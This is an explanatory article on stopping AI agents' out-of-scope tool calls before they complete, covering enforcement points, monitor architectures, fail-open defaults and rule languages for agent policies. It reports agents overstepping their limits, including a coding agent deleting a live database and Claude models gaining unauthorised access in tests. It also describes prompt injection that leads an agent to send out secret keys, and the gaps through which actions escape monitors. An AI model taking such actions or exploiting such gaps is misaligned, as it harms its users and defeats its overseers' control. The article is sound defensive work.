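# Blocking out-of-scope AI agent actions before they complete, and when to alert the owner instead

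## What it means to stop an agent's action before it completes

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A tool is any operation that other software carries out at the model's request, such as running a command, reading a file, changing a customer's record or sending an email. Agents are used most in software engineering, and less in customer service, sales and finance. An agent that can change records may change the wrong one. Stopping an agent's action before it completes means checking the model's request before it takes effect, and refusing it if it goes beyond what the agent is allowed to do.

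### From request to effect

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into operations. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the operation, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message, and one user request can set off hundreds of operations.

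Each such request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments in a fixed format that a program can read. *How tool use works*, a technical guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything itself. The customer's application reads the name and arguments, performs the operation and sends back the result. Blocking an action therefore depends on intervening after the model requests it and before the operation runs. But the customer doesn't control this step for some tools, such as web search and code execution. Anthropic's own servers run those operations, which have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives a record of them.

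Suppose an agent calls a tool to delete a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. At first the deletion is only a proposal, a few lines of text that can be discarded without consequence. The call then reaches an enforcement point, where software checks it against a policy (the rules for which calls the agent may make) and can block it. If the call passes, the action starts when the request reaches the system that will carry it out, and completes when the volume is gone. Some actions, such as a large upload, take a while to complete, so interrupting them partway still prevents part of the effect, but a deletion may finish too quickly for that.

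An incident in April 2026 shows how quickly an agent can act. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An agent from the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It deleted a storage volume, and with it the live database, in about nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, the founder, said there was no confirmation step.

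Whether anyone can reverse a completed action depends on the system that carried it out. PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once with no option to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. It restored the lost data within about 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, though by Crane's count the disruption had lasted 30 hours.

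Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion. A backup can replace a lost database, but once a confidential file has reached an outside server, removing the copy does not show that nobody read it. Most agent actions are much less serious. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from customers of the company's public interface. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer. The figure covers one provider's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly half of it software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo. The researchers also could see only part of what happened downstream, so some of the apparent actions may have been simulations.

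### Authorised scope and technical permission

An agent's authorised scope is the set of actions, data and destinations it may use for the current task. Its technical permission is whatever the connected systems will let it do. The two differ because those systems mostly check credentials, which establish who is calling and what that caller can reach, but not what the agent has been asked to do.

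In the PocketOS case the agent had a working access token, so Railway's interface accepted the deletion as it would have from an engineer's script. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest access Railway offers. Yet nobody had asked for a deletion. According to Abdelwahab, the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Crane published a reply in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but even without it, the action clearly did not match the task.

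A narrower credential would have prevented the loss. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, argues for giving agents permissions for the task rather than permanently, because an agent without permission to delete production data can't delete it, however its instructions are worded. Where possible, this is the better protection, since nobody has to judge what the user meant.

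Withholding the power that an agent could misuse is often not possible, because the task needs it. In *Agents Without Guardrails*, Dasher (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs to look up customer records and start refunds. The credential that lets it issue one refund, which is its job, also lets it issue hundreds or download thousands of records, which is probably outside its job. To tell these actions apart, a check has to compare the tool call with the task.

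Somebody therefore has to state the limits of the task. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Ordinary users rarely give this much detail, so the check must infer the scope from a sentence or two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cautious approach. In auto mode, a setting of the company's coding agent, a second AI model judges proposed tool calls in place of the user. Its instructions treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a user who types "can we fix this?" has not yet authorised a fix.

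### Why agents go out of scope

The auto mode document sorts the reasons for a dangerous action into four.

The first is overeager help, in which the agent understands the user's goal but does more to achieve it than the user would approve. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

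An agent can also misjudge what its action will affect. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on live websites during its internal tests. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times, expecting one more confirmation page.

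In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. A project file might contain an instruction to send the project's secret keys to an outside web address "for validation". An agent that treats this instruction as legitimate will act on the attacker's behalf.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic gives the example of a model that disobeys its user to protect another model.

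When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it wrote that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice. Its position had shifted by the end of August. Claude models had by then gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic attributed this partly to two alignment failures. The models may have used motivated reasoning to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Neither failure is quite a goal of the model's own, and the second looks much like overeager help with higher stakes. Anthropic also blamed the test set-up because the prompt told Claude it had no internet access when it did, which would make part of the episode an honest mistake.

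The categories overlap, and the PocketOS deletion fits at least two of them, which is the practical reason for using the same block against all four. A month after reporting the first incidents, Anthropic was still re-running its models under altered conditions and inspecting their internal states to find out why they had acted as they did. A check on a tool call has to finish while the call waits, and it can because it needs only the action and the scope. Sending secret keys to an address the user never mentioned is out of scope whether the agent was hijacked, confused or trying to be useful.

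This argument has limits. Anthropic tuned its reviewer model to overeager help and honest mistakes, the causes for which it had real examples, so the model may not catch the other two as often. Blocking also works only when the cause leads to an out-of-scope tool call. Anthropic's blog lists mislabelling a transcript as a misaligned behaviour, and an agent could do that using only the tools and data its task allows. The cause also matters after an action is blocked, because a vague instruction and a poisoned file need different remedies.

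### Four responses and two errors

A check on an agent's tool call can lead to four responses. Allowing the call lets it run. Alerting sends a message about the call to the owner, the person responsible for it, but does not by itself stop anything. Holding pauses the call until a person approves or refuses it. Blocking refuses the call outright, so it has no effect. An action may have two owners, one responsible for the agent and one responsible for the data or system the action touches. For example, a sales team may run an agent that tries to export the finance department's records.

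A system can also combine these responses. The classifier that Anthropic built for its own cybersecurity tests after the summer's incidents blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the whole task and alerts a human. That makes sense when a model is trying to break out of a test environment but would be excessive for a misnamed file, so many systems assign each flagged action a severity tier that determines the response.

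Any such check makes two kinds of error. A false block stops a legitimate action, and a miss lets an out-of-scope action through. Making a check stricter usually reduces misses but increases false blocks. The two error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, five of them out of scope, and a check stops four of those five along with ten legitimate calls. The check's miss rate is one in five, or 20%, and its false-block rate is ten in 995, or about 1%. Even with that low false-block rate, ten of the 14 calls it stopped were legitimate, so the agent's users will mostly experience the check as an obstacle.

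### How common the problem is

In August 2026, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, 65% of whom said an agent had acted outside its intended scope at their organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* divides this group into the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and the 35.6% who reported a near miss that someone caught first. TechInformed reported that slightly over a third of respondents knew of no such case.

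The survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, sells software that checks agents' tool calls against a policy, so it has an interest in a large number. The sample also leans towards organisations with something to report, since all of them had at least 1,000 employees and were already deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. On the other hand, respondents could report only what they had noticed. The 65% is also not a rate per action, because a company with one stray tool call in a million counts the same as a company with one every day.

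A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. It drew 445 responses in late 2025 from organisations of all sizes. Zenity, another vendor of agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The two surveys' samples and wording differ too much to treat the increase from 53% to 65% as a trend, but both suggest that out-of-scope action is common among organisations that use agents.

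Only 34.2% of EMA's respondents evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Another 37.6% rely on periodic policy reviews and 21.3% on standing permissions. A periodic review may narrow an agent's access next month, but it comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Standing permissions are often broad as well. Only 32.7% of respondents limited agents to the minimum access, though 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more than they needed.

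## Where and when the check runs

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent fixes it and then, without being asked, starts a push, which sends the changed code to a repository (a shared store of code) on a remote server such as GitHub. The push passes through the harness, the operating system and the network before it reaches the server, and a check at any of these places, or on the server itself, can stop it. The location determines how much information the check has about the push and which of the agent's other actions it will miss.

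### The route of a push

The model outputs a tool call containing a shell command for the harness to run, typically `git push origin main`. Git manages versions of the code, `origin` is a short name for the remote repository, and `main` is the branch to update.

The harness is the earliest enforcement point and the one with the most information about the task. It holds the user's request and the conversation as well as the command, so a check there can compare what the user wanted with what the agent is about to do. In Claude Code, for example, a user can write a rule that requires approval for any command beginning with `git push`, according to Anthropic's documentation. A block in the harness leaves nothing to clean up, because no process has started. But the command's text doesn't contain the code that git will send, and it may identify the server only by a nickname, such as `origin`,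 that doesn't reveal the server's address.

If the call passes, the operating system starts git as a process. Git must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, so a check in the kernel can read file paths and network addresses. The check has no access to the user's request, and it can't read the code in transit because git encrypts the connection. If the kernel blocks git before any data leaves the machine, it prevents the push. Once data has started to leave, killing the process may only cut the transfer short.

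Many organisations send outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program that can relay or block it. Claude Code's own proxy by default checks only the name of the destination server, so it can block all connections to GitHub but can't tell a push from a download. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can distinguish them, as NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* demonstrates with OpenShell, software that runs an agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. The agent writes a short script and tries to add it to a GitHub repository. The proxy checks the request type and the repository's path against a policy that allows only reading there, and blocks the request before it reaches GitHub. The user then permits writing to that one repository, and the next attempt succeeds.

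The remote server can refuse a push after the data arrives but before the branch changes. That is soon enough to prevent a broken `main` branch but too late to stop confidential code from leaving the company. The company's own proxy is the last point where that code can be blocked. A company also can't rely on a server-side check when the agent pushes to a server that somebody else runs.

### The reference monitor

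Criteria for judging such checks long predate AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's plan for protecting that computer against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program. The plan relies on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. An AI agent with a working credential and a command line has powers similar to that user's, even if it has no malicious intent.

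Anderson listed three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A later passage on certification adds that it must be impossible to circumvent, which modern accounts treat as a fourth requirement. This differs in emphasis from "always invoked" because a check may run on every request that reaches it while other requests bypass it.

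One of Anderson's examples, the HIS 635 computer, fails all of these requirements at once. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating GCOS III as the checking mechanism didn't solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had broken into it.

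Each enforcement point on a push's route meets some requirements better than others. A check in the harness runs on every tool call the harness handles, but it doesn't cover what a command does after it starts. Tampering is also a risk, because the harness usually keeps its settings on the machine where the agent's commands run. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code therefore stops those commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, even in folders where they may change everything else.

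The kernel is much harder to tamper with, since ordinary programs can't alter its rules. But it applies those rules only to processes that someone has placed under them. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools or any local tool servers. The Linux kernel is also hard to verify because it is far larger than GCOS III.

A proxy can be a small program that runs where the agent has no access. On Linux, a command inside Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through the proxy, but the proxy cannot stop an agent from deleting a local file. The remote server receives every push to its repositories and is out of the agent's reach, so it is the best of the four places to protect those repositories. The server still has to check more than the credential, because the credential used in the PocketOS deletion was valid.

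No single placement meets all of Anderson's requirements. Anderson also warned that security added to a finished system is unlikely to withstand a malicious user, and most checks on agents are added this way. But this is a high standard, meant for certifying a machine against spies. An overeager agent that runs an ordinary `git push` isn't trying to evade the check, so even a check with gaps will stop it.

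### Four architectures

Where an organisation places the check depends largely on what it controls. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for systems that check agents' actions and compares four ways to build such a system.

A protocol gateway is a proxy between the agent and its tool servers that handles requests in a standard format, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools. SDK instrumentation uses a software development kit (a library of ready-made code) to put the check inside the agent's program. A kernel monitor intercepts the requests that processes make to the operating system. Vendor integration is for agents that run on another company's servers. Before each tool call, the vendor's software queries a policy service that the customer controls. The ratings below are Errico's judgements,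 not measurements.

| Architecture | What the organisation must control | Information about the task | Resistance to bypass | Works for agents a vendor hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Network | Limited | High | No |
| SDK instrumentation | Agent's code | Full | Medium | No |
| Kernel monitor | Host machine | None | Very high | No |
| Vendor integration | Policy only | Depends on vendor | Depends on vendor | Yes |

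Among the architectures an organisation can run itself, those with more information about the task are easier to bypass. Code inside the agent's program can read the user's original request and the model's reasoning, but a programmer may forget to route a tool through it. A kernel monitor is harder to bypass but has less information. It can block a connection to a known malicious address, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular push. It therefore doesn't satisfy the specification alone, and Errico recommends it as a backstop behind one of the other three architectures.

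The "high" rating for gateways holds only if the network forces all tool traffic through the gateway. Errico notes that gateways don't cover shell commands, local files or direct web requests. The push in the example is a shell command, so it would never reach an MCP gateway.

Vendor integration depends on trust because the customer can't inspect the vendor's servers. Errico requires the vendor to wait for the policy service's answer before the tool has any effect, and to let customers choose to have the action refused if no answer comes. If a vendor offers no such connection, the organisation can check requests only at the tools and data it exposes to the agent.

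### Measured coverage

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tested how the position of a check affects how much of an agent's activity it covers. They identified 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a tool call over the web, a subprocess or a direct network connection. They worked out which of these paths each of eight layouts would check.

| Layout | Paths checked, by analysis (of 15) |
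|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 |
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1, plus 1 that the network block prevents |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 3, plus 1 that the network block prevents |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 |
| Harness's permission checks plus a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 |
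| Kernel | 13 |

In most layouts, the coverage of a few other paths depends on how the system is configured, and the table leaves these paths out. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives the check more information about each call but doesn't cover any new paths. Layouts above the kernel all miss five paths, including processes that keep running after the tool call returns and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. The products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are concentrated in the layouts with narrow coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

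A test of the analysis ran 15 fixed actions on real deployments of each layout, using two harnesses and several existing products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. A script replayed the same actions each time, with no AI model involved. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the results didn't depend on the products' own logs.

The system that combined harness checks with a gateway checked all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions, including file writes, credential reads and network connections, took effect unchecked. The kernel-level product, ActPlane, also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. Its total is well short of the 13 paths in the table because a kernel monitor covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. Going by these figures,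 the two systems together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although no run combined them.

The 15 actions belong to only four of the 15 paths, so the coverage of the other eleven is inferred from analysis. "Checked" means only that an action went through an enforcement point, whether or not the verdict was right. One of the five escaping paths, file and network operations that the harness process performs itself, is open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-editing tools as an example, but Anthropic's documentation says that permission rules apply to those tools before they run, so at least part of the path has a check in that harness.

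### A worked interceptor

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a complete SDK interceptor. Aegis modifies the library that an agent's program uses to communicate with its model, and it supports 14 common agent frameworks. When the model returns a tool call, the modified library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate, three-stage checking service and pauses the agent until the service returns a verdict.

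Aegis first extracts the text from a call's arguments. Arguments can contain lists within lists, and a simple filter may look only at the top level. Aegis collects text down to 32 levels, up to 10,000 pieces, and flags the call as suspicious if it has to cut anything off.

Next it scans the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, including malicious database commands, paths to sensitive files, and personal data. It gives the contents of the arguments more weight than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass just because the tool has a harmless name.

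Finally, it compares the call with the organisation's own policies. It allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks calls that violate a policy, and holds high- and critical-risk calls for a person to decide. The agent stays paused for up to five minutes during a hold.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. The result shows that the patterns work on the kinds of attack they describe, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the system may miss. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, a perfect score on so few would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

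Aegis wrongly blocked six of 500 legitimate calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that analyses data all day would therefore run into this block often, while one that edits text might never do so. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools.

Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically needs between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the difference. A checking service on a distant server would add more delay.

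The scan is fast partly because it looks only for signs of attack, but an out-of-scope action may show none. For example, `git push origin main` contains no suspicious file path or malicious database command. Aegis has a pattern for data leaving the organisation, but it requires a large payload and an outside web address in the arguments, and the push command has neither. An organisation would have to write a policy about pushes to catch it. Aegis also doesn't cover requests that bypass the modified library.

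### Synchronous checks and asynchronous monitors

Aegis is a synchronous check, so the tool call waits for the verdict. An asynchronous monitor reviews the action while it runs or afterwards. This doesn't delay the agent and allows a longer review, but the verdict may come too late to stop the action.

OpenAI runs an asynchronous monitor on traffic to its application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says the monitor reviews a model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions. It focuses on consequential actions, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The monitor applies to OpenAI's Astra models, according to *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

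Whether the monitor can stop an agent depends on how the customer's software connects to OpenAI, a technical choice that seems unrelated to safety. To stop a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise the next request as part of it. In the Responses API, it can do this if the customer uses persisted reasoning (which carries the model's reasoning from one request to the next), a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) or OpenAI's compaction (which condenses a long conversation). If the customer uses none of these, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send an alert, but it doesn't stop the conversation automatically. The monitor doesn't cover the Chat Completions API, though other safety checks apply there.

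Even when a stop works, it doesn't undo what the agent has done. In the push example, the customer's application runs `git push` and sends the result back with its next request. OpenAI can refuse that request, but by then the code is on the remote server. OpenAI refuses by returning an error message, and the application must then halt any other actions it has under way. OpenAI cautions that an alert marked "paused" confirms only that its system registered a block, not that the agent stopped.

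Such a monitor is useful against harm that builds up. If an agent is copying thousands of files one at a time, stopping it after the first hundred protects the rest. The monitor can do little against a single irreversible action unless it reaches a verdict before the action completes, and OpenAI advises customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. A mistaken stop can't always be reversed. Users can resume some paused chats in ChatGPT and Codex after reviewing the findings, but OpenAI provides no way to resume a stopped API conversation.

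### When the checker does not answer

A synchronous check needs a rule for what happens to the waiting call if the checker crashes or takes too long. The system can either refuse the call (fail closed) or let it run (fail open). The gateway in Errico's comparison naturally fails closed, because it can't forward anything when it is down. When the harness calls a separate checker, its designers have to choose between failing closed and failing open.

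Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building business agents, is an example of vendor integration. A customer can connect an outside security service, which Copilot Studio consults before every tool call. According to Microsoft's developer guide, the service receives the user's message, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools and the values the agent would pass to the tool. It has one second to return "allow" or "block". If it doesn't respond in time, the agent proceeds with the call.

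When Microsoft announced the feature, it said that the agent would assume approval if the security service didn't respond in time. That is still the default, but Microsoft's current instructions for administrators, which are still a preview, include a setting to block the action instead when the service returns an error or doesn't respond in time. The same page also says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, without mentioning the setting. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for one security service that connects this way, clarifies that after one second Copilot Studio does whatever the administrator has chosen.

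A one-second limit is ample for a pattern scanner like Aegis but tight for a reviewer model, if such a model takes the one to 30 seconds that Yuan and colleagues give as typical. Under the default setting, every late answer counts as approval, so a slow reviewer could let through many out-of-scope actions even if its judgments are accurate.

Claude Code also fails open in places. Users can attach a hook, a script of their own that runs before a tool call and can deny it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that returns no decision doesn't approve the call, which then goes through the normal permission rules. But in the July 2025 documentation, only one specific error code from a hook blocked the call, and after any other error the action went ahead. Recent versions let users choose to block it instead. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs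 commands without the sandbox. Administrators can change a setting to make it refuse to start.

Failing open keeps the organisation's agents running when the security service has a fault, but nothing checks them during that time, possibly without anybody noticing. An organisation that installs a checker and keeps the defaults may believe that out-of-scope actions are always blocked, when they are blocked only while the checker is working and responds quickly enough.

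### Between the check and the action

A check approves a description of an action slightly before the action happens. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. When `git push origin main` runs, git looks up the address for `origin` in the repository's settings and sends whatever commits `main` holds at that moment. If the address or the commits change after the check, the approved command has a different effect.

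Holding a call for approval lengthens the gap between the check and the action. Aegis pauses the whole agent during a hold, so the agent can't change anything while it waits, but a colleague or another program might. If a reviewer approves a push after four minutes, the code may have changed since the agent asked.

The gap also exists because one approved command can start many other processes. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that the security company Sysdig found the kernel records about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. This is a vendor's early figure for its own product, but the general point is uncontroversial. A command to run a program's tests, for instance, may start dozens of processes. A check on the command's text allows or blocks all of them based on that one line. Some may keep running after the tool call ends,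 when no check in the harness applies to what they do.

Limits can be enforced while a command runs as well as before it starts. Claude Code does both. Its permission rules check the command's text beforehand, and the operating system then restricts which files and servers the running process can reach. Anthropic notes that this restriction holds even if a command does more than its name suggests. Sysdig's product also tries to block a forbidden action before it starts, and it kills the process if the action gets through.

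Another approach is to check the action as late as possible and withhold whatever is needed to complete it until the check passes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that does this for the version of Claude Code that runs in Anthropic's cloud. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential for authenticating to the proxy. The proxy inspects the actual push, including the branch it would update, and only then attaches the token that GitHub accepts. Because the proxy immediately forwards the push it has checked, there is almost no gap between the check and the action, and a push that bypassed the proxy would lack a valid token. The proxy can confirm that the push is going to the right branch, but checking whether the user wanted a push at all belongs in the harness, where the user's request is available.

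## Writing the authorised scope as rules

A proxy can confirm that a push is going to the right branch only if someone has specified the allowed branches in a form a program can evaluate. A request such as "fix the rounding bug in the billing code" is too loose to compare directly with a tool call. A rule replaces part of the request with a test that has a definite answer, such as whether a push is going to the billing repository.

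### The decision function

Agentao is an open-source harness that developers can build into their own applications. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe its check as a function with four inputs and three possible outputs:

```
decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) → ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY
```

The state is the information the harness has about the session, including how much freedom the user has given the agent. PROMPT is a hold, and DENY is a block.

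Each rule has an outcome and applies only if a call meets all three of its conditions, which cover the tool's name, the arguments and the state. In one case study, a company uses an agent to answer support tickets, and a rule lets the agent send a reply only if the call's confidence value is at least 0.9. A program can check this threshold exactly, but the model supplies the confidence value, so the rule is only as reliable as the model's assessment of its own replies.

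Several rules may match the same call, so Agentao goes through them in a fixed order and stops as soon as it has an answer:

1. Built-in safety checks deny actions that the harness never permits.
2. In read-only mode, the harness denies any tool that can change something.
3. Restrictions for the current run deny whatever they match.
4. Rules from the user or the host application allow, hold or deny the call.
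5. Rules for the current mode do the same. The mode for editing a project, for example, allows controlled file edits, holds broad shell commands and denies destructive ones.
6. If no rule matches, the harness holds the call if the tool carries a confirmation flag, and otherwise allows it.

The first three steps can only deny, so no allow rule can override them. But a broad allow rule at step 4 takes effect before the mode's ban on destructive commands at step 5. At the last step, Agentao denies malformed calls and tools it doesn't recognise, but runs any recognised tool that no rule mentions and nobody has flagged. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on accurate tool descriptions, and they haven't measured how often its decisions are right.

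### Trigger, check and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples concerns payments:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the system consult the rule, in this case a proposed transfer. The check is a list of predicates, which are short functions that return true or false. The exclamation mark means "not". If every predicate is true, the system carries out the enforcement, which here means holding the transfer until the user has inspected it. A rule can also end the agent's task, make the model re-examine its plan, or run a substitute action the rule's author chose in advance. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead.

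Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent, giving it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. In two categories, the agent never wrote the flaw it was asked for. In the others, the rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run (91%). Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, about one in six. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 categories, so the result shows that the rule language can express such rules, but is little evidence of how they would handle risks the researchers didn't foresee. Evaluating the conditions took about three milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the agent.

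### One agent, three calls

Consider a coding agent whose task is to fix a bug in the repository `acme/billing`. It may push code only to that repository, and only to branches it has created for the task. Using Agentao's three outcomes, and taking the first line that applies, the rules could be:

```
trigger: git push
  repository is not acme/billing           → DENY
  agent created the branch for this task   → ALLOW
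  any other branch                         → PROMPT
```

The agent then proposes three pushes.

| Proposed call | Repository | Created for this task? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin agent/fix-rounding` | `acme/billing` | Yes | Allow |
| `git push origin main` | `acme/billing` | No | Hold |
| `git push demo agent/fix-rounding` | `acme/public-demo` | Not checked | Block |

The first push goes to the right repository, and the harness has a record of the agent creating the branch, so the call runs. The second goes to the right repository but the wrong branch. A person might still want it, so the harness holds it. The third fails at the first line, so the harness doesn't need to check the branch.

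The rules need two facts that the command's text doesn't contain. One is the address behind `origin` or `demo`, which the harness has to look up before it can evaluate the first line. Auto mode similarly now checks whether a push's destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other fact, who created the branch, comes from the session's state. A simpler rule that allowed any branch whose name starts with `agent/` would also let the agent overwrite another agent's work.

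Even these rules capture only part of the scope. The user asked for a fix and may not have wanted any push yet, but the rules allow the first call. They also apply only to `git push`, so any other tool that can change a branch needs its own rules.

### Policies for a single task

Standing rules suit an agent that does the same kind of work every day better than they suit a general assistant, whose authorised actions depend on the task. For example, the assistant should send money if the user has asked it to refund a friend, but not if the user asked only for a summary of their inbox.

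*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a research system from Google, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work. It doesn't see emails, web pages or anything else an attacker might control, so injected instructions can't influence the policy.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the system blocks everything else. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy makes the agent read the list of invoices before paying, fixes the recipient as Acme, and requires the amount to match the invoice. The amount cannot be written into the policy in advance because the agent finds it only during the task, so Sapien stores the results of earlier calls and checks later calls against them. If a call could belong to either of two subtasks, Sapien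 considers both until a later call rules one out.

The scope can't always be determined from the request. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy at first permits only fetching the list, and the model writes the remaining rules after reading it. This exposes the model to outside text. The user has chosen to take instructions from the list, but an attacker who can edit it can also change the policy. If ordinary code can't test a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can include a narrow yes-or-no question for a model to answer. A wrong "yes" can't permit a call that the other conditions forbid.

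### How well Sapien's policies held

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks such as banking and travel booking, and on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks are longer and use realistic applications. They paired the tasks with attackers' goals. They assumed the attacker already controlled the agent, rather than launching attacks, and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the goal. They also assumed any model judging text from the attacker would be fooled. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

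| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 of those attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The tool list performs poorly on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals there require tools that the task also needs. Over four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien left open depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon pairing, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. A rule can restrict the agent to the right file but can't check whether the summary is true.

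The policies had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did with no policy, and on the full Toolathlon set the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Some failures occurred because a policy was based on a wrong guess about the data. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury".

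The added time is a larger drawback. Checking a call against the fixed conditions takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model. Without a policy, whole tasks took 12 to 62 seconds on average. On Toolathlon, where tasks are longer, using a policy raised the average task time from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Confining the model to facts

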